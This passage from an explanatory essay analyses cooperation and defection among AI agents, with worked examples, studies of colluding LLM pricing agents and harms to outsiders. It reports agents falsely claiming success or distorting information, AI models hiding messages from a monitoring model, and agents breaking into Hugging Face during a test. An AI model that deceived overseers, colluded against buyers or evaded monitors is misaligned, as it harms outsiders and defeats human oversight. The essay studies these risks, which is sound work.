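None of these arguments requires agents to contribute as much as possible. Dafoe and colleagues define the aim as helping agents improve their joint welfare, and a group that did this well wouldn't assign 100 assistants to work that needs 68. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) count an outcome among agents whose aims partly differ as a failure if someone could do better without anyone else doing worse. By that standard, having 100 helpers on the original index, which needed only 50, was a failure of cooperation.

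### A tolerated share

Tolerating defectors makes most sense when the operator can't direct the agents, or when removing the last defectors would cost more than the harm they do, as in Becker's and Stigler's models. On this index, tolerating some would be reasonable even if neither condition held, because the first 32 idle assistants do almost no harm.

Keeping the number of idle assistants near 32 is difficult. Suppose each assistant decides for itself and has a 68% chance of trying to contribute. An average of 32 are idle, but the number varies from hour to hour, so the index receives the 60 contributions it needs only 86% of the time. The expected total is 203, barely more than if all 100 contributed. A 74% chance would be about the best, with an expected total of 224, but someone would have to set the chance at that level and keep it there.

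If users copy whoever earns more, the average won't stay at the right level either. Increasing the number of idle assistants from 32 to 40 cuts the expected total from 231 to 49.

### Excusing agents by rule

An operator that can direct its agents can publish a list of 68 assistants to work each hour and excuse the other 32. The group saves the same 32 units that free-riders would have saved, without depending on the number of free-riders staying low. An excused assistant still counts as a defector while it is idle, like a resting fire ant, but it breaks no rule. Other users gain nothing by copying its set-up, because the assistant earns more only when it is excused.

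If the operator rotates the duty, each assistant works 17 hours in every 25 and averages 2.31 units an hour. If the operator always excuses the same assistants, they average 2.99 and the others average 1.99.

Assistants on the list still have an incentive to defect. Each one on duty gives up 1 unit to raise the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, which is worth only 0.02 units to that assistant, so the operator still has to check that the 68 do their work. But checking is simpler than when tolerating a share of defectors, because any idle assistant on the list is breaking a rule.

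Honest reports of failure can help even more than having spare contributors. If there is time to replace an assistant that reports a failure, the operator can start with 60 assistants and call in others as needed. This takes about 63 attempts on average and gives an expected total of 237.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI agents with fixed roles kept to them strictly, often carrying on with their own part when they should have asked a question. Performance was worst when the assignment was only partly clear. Agents followed very clear assignments well and adapted to very vague ones.

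Huang and colleagues also warn that shared rewards and penalties for idling can push agents out of their roles. An operator that excuses some assistants should therefore make sure no other part of the system penalises them for idling.

All the agents must also follow the same rule. Hammond and colleagues trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Together, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. An operator could cause similar trouble by sending out two versions of a duty list.

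Eight spare assistants protect only against independent failures. Suppose instead that all the assistants on duty fail together 5% of the time, perhaps because they run on the same model. Assigning 60 then succeeds 95% of the time, and assigning 100 does no better. A reserve that runs on a different model would help.

### Welfare with no target for cooperation

The only reason to excuse exactly 32 assistants is that this gives the highest total, so an operator could maximize the total directly without setting a level of cooperation. Han and colleagues and the review *Cooperation versus social welfare* both argue for this because more cooperation can mean lower welfare. Nguyen and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to benchmarks for comparing multi-agent systems. The catastrophe game shows why this matters, because its Grok groups always reached the target but paid far too much to do so.

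A fixed target for cooperation can also go out of date. If better software means that the index needs only 40 contributions, an operator will find this out by testing different numbers and comparing the totals, but not by only checking whether 68 assistants are contributing.

An operator that wants to maximise welfare needs a measure of welfare that doesn't rise just because it pays larger rewards. In Nguyen and colleagues' 2025 model, some rewards are worth more to the cooperators than they cost the institution, so every payment adds to total welfare. Welfare then rises without limit as the rewards grow, even after larger rewards stop affecting cooperation. An operator that measured welfare this way would conclude that it should keep raising rewards forever.

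Welfare is also a poor goal to give individual agents. In the earlier traffic example, altruistic van drivers tried to minimise the total delay and made the average journey longer. It is safer for the operator to compare rules by their effect on welfare, then give the agents the rule it chooses.

### Harms that spare contributors can't cover

So far, all four goals have concerned agents that withhold contributions. An assistant that skips upkeep withholds one unit, which a spare contributor can make up. An agent that deceives, sabotages or breaks a safety rule can do far more harm in a single act.

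Suppose the operator starts with 60 assistants and replaces any that report a failure. An assistant that openly declines to help does almost no harm, because another takes its place. But if an assistant reports success without doing the work, the index is one contribution short, and the group loses all 200 units of benefit. The operator could assign a few extra assistants to allow for false reports, but it would need another way to estimate how many false reports to expect.

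Huang and colleagues studied this kind of deception in a chain of agents, where one agent has information that the others need. That agent may omit, distort or invent details to improve its own payoff. The later agents then act on a false report while appearing to coordinate successfully.

The earlier enforcement formula gives a much lower target for sabotage than for ordinary defection. When each defector did 10 units of harm, the best number to leave was three. If each saboteur does 1,000 units, the best number is 0.3, so the group should have no saboteurs most of the time.

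Experience is also a poor guide to how dangerous it is to break a safety rule. Suppose agents have broken a rule 50 times and nothing has gone wrong. At the usual 95% confidence level, the chance of disaster could still be as high as 6% per breach. If a disaster would destroy 10,000 units, the expected loss is up to 600 units per breach.

Breaking some rules is harmless or even useful, as it was when pedestrians ignored the keep-right rule. An operator can judge a rule by how much harm a single breach could do and whether anyone would notice in time to correct it. If a rule is useless, changing it is better than letting agents break it, because Vaid's agents copied cheats most readily when the system had accepted them.

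### When cooperation harms outsiders

Agents can cooperate perfectly with each other and still make everyone else worse off. Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs 2 to make. Of ten possible buyers, the first would pay up to 10, the second up to 9, and so on down to 1.

| | Sellers' profit | Buyers' gain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sellers charge 6 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| One seller undercuts and charges 5 | 18 | 15 | 33 |
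| Both sellers charge 2 | 0 | 36 | 36 |

A seller cooperates by keeping its price at 6, and each seller earns 10 if both do. If one undercuts the other, it gets all the customers and earns 18, while the other earns nothing. The sellers' combined earnings are therefore 18 with one defector (S + T) and 20 with none (2R), so if only the sellers count, the best mix contains no defectors. If the buyers count too, one defector raises the total by 3, and the total is highest when both sellers defect.

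A cartel like this lasts only if its members care enough about future profits. Suppose that once either seller undercuts, both charge 2 from then on. Undercutting earns 18 once, while keeping to the high price earns 10 in every round. If a seller values each round's profit at a fraction δ of the previous round's, keeping to the high price is worth a total of 10/(1 − δ). This is at least 18 when δ is 4/9 or more, so a seller with a lower δ will break up the cartel.

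*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes autonomous algorithmic collusion, in which algorithms set prices above the competitive level although nobody designed them to collude. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how easily such collusion breaks down. Their agents ran on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The researchers made agents patient or short-sighted by prompting them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

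| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |

The short-sighted agent is a defector that helps buyers, though it only halves the overcharge. Differences between agents don't always help buyers. When the models differed in size, the smaller one followed the larger one's prices, so prices stayed nearly as high as with identical agents. Adding a third seller raised prices further.

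It isn't clear how well instructions can prevent collusion. Keppo and colleagues found that another model, GPT-5-mini, responded to prompts telling it not to collude. Huang and colleagues, who also saw simulated sellers drift into high prices, found that such warnings were often not enough when nothing in the market enforced them.

Similar evidence comes from real markets, although the software there was simpler. Hammond and colleagues describe a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors. According to Keppo and colleagues, a later version of that study found that margins rose only where every local competitor had adopted an algorithm. A single station that held out may therefore have protected drivers from higher prices.

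In the United States, renters accused the software company RealPage and about 50 apartment owners and operators of using its software to collude on rents. Strupp (2026) reports in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million to renters. When the Justice Department announced a separate proposed settlement, it said that "competing companies must make independent pricing decisions". That settlement would stop landlords from using the software to track each other through confidential data, but Newsday reported that RealPage would pay no damages under it and admit no wrongdoing. The settlements therefore don't establish how much the software raised rents.

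Harm can come from businesses with different roles in a market, as well as from competitors acting alike. *Institutional AI* (2026) cites research in which shopping platforms and sellers separately learned to exploit the biases of AI shopping agents. Their strategies complemented each other and harmed consumers, even though the platforms and sellers had no agreement.

Outsiders can also be other agents in the same system. Huang and colleagues had agents compete for cheap computing time and let them pay a fee to secure a place in the queue. Two agents could end up moving each other's jobs forward while delaying everyone else's. An operator who measured only how well those two worked together would have considered the result a success.

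Cooperation is especially dangerous between an AI system and the AI that monitors it. Hammond and colleagues point out that many proposals for making AI safe depend on such systems not colluding. They also describe 2024 experiments in which one model hid messages to another in ordinary text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 did this undetected 26% of the time. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working together during a cybersecurity test broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. The evaluation organisation METR later investigated the incident.

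Dafoe and colleagues accept that societies are right to forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam. They leave open how to tell in general when better cooperation does more harm than good. An operator therefore has to decide whose welfare counts before it can choose a target. For example, if buyers' welfare counts, the operator should aim for no cooperation among the members of a cartel.

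### What to measure

Choosing a target starts with measuring welfare at several mixes of cooperators and defectors. Willis and colleagues did this for their collective and selfish programs, running each mix 200 times with a fresh random draw. An operator could do the same with a copy of its own system, choosing at random which agents sit idle and subtracting the cost of monitoring from each total. The random choice matters because agents that become idle on their own may differ from the rest in other ways.

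The operator should also find out how steeply welfare falls near the threshold. With 68 assistants assigned to the index, adding four lowers the expected total by about 3 units, while removing four lowers it by 38, so assigning too many is much safer than assigning too few. The result is just as sensitive to the failure rate. If assistants fail 10% of the time instead of 5%, a group of 68 reaches the threshold only 76% of the time, and the operator needs 74 to get back above 99%.

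The operator would be slow to notice such a change by waiting for the index to fail. At a failure rate of 5%, 68 assistants fall short only about once in 150 hours, so a few days without a shortfall prove little. Tracking the number of successful contributions is faster. That number averages 64.6 at a failure rate of 5% and 61.2 at 10%, and it usually varies by only about two from hour to hour, so the operator could detect the drop within a few hours.

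An operator can measure drift by starting several copies of the system with different shares of idle agents and letting users change their set-ups as usual. If all the copies move towards the same share, the real system will probably end up there too, whatever target the operator announces. If they settle at different shares, the starting point matters, and a temporary disturbance could change the outcome permanently.

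Measuring harm to outsiders requires data from people who don't use the system. Keppo and colleagues compared their agents' prices with what sellers would charge if each considered only the current round. An operator can look for a similar baseline in which its agents act independently. The operator should count deception, sabotage and breaches of safety rules separately, because a high average total can hide a single serious incident. For the shared index, the outsiders include the owners of the websites the assistants visit, so the operator could check whether those sites slow down when the assistants are busy.
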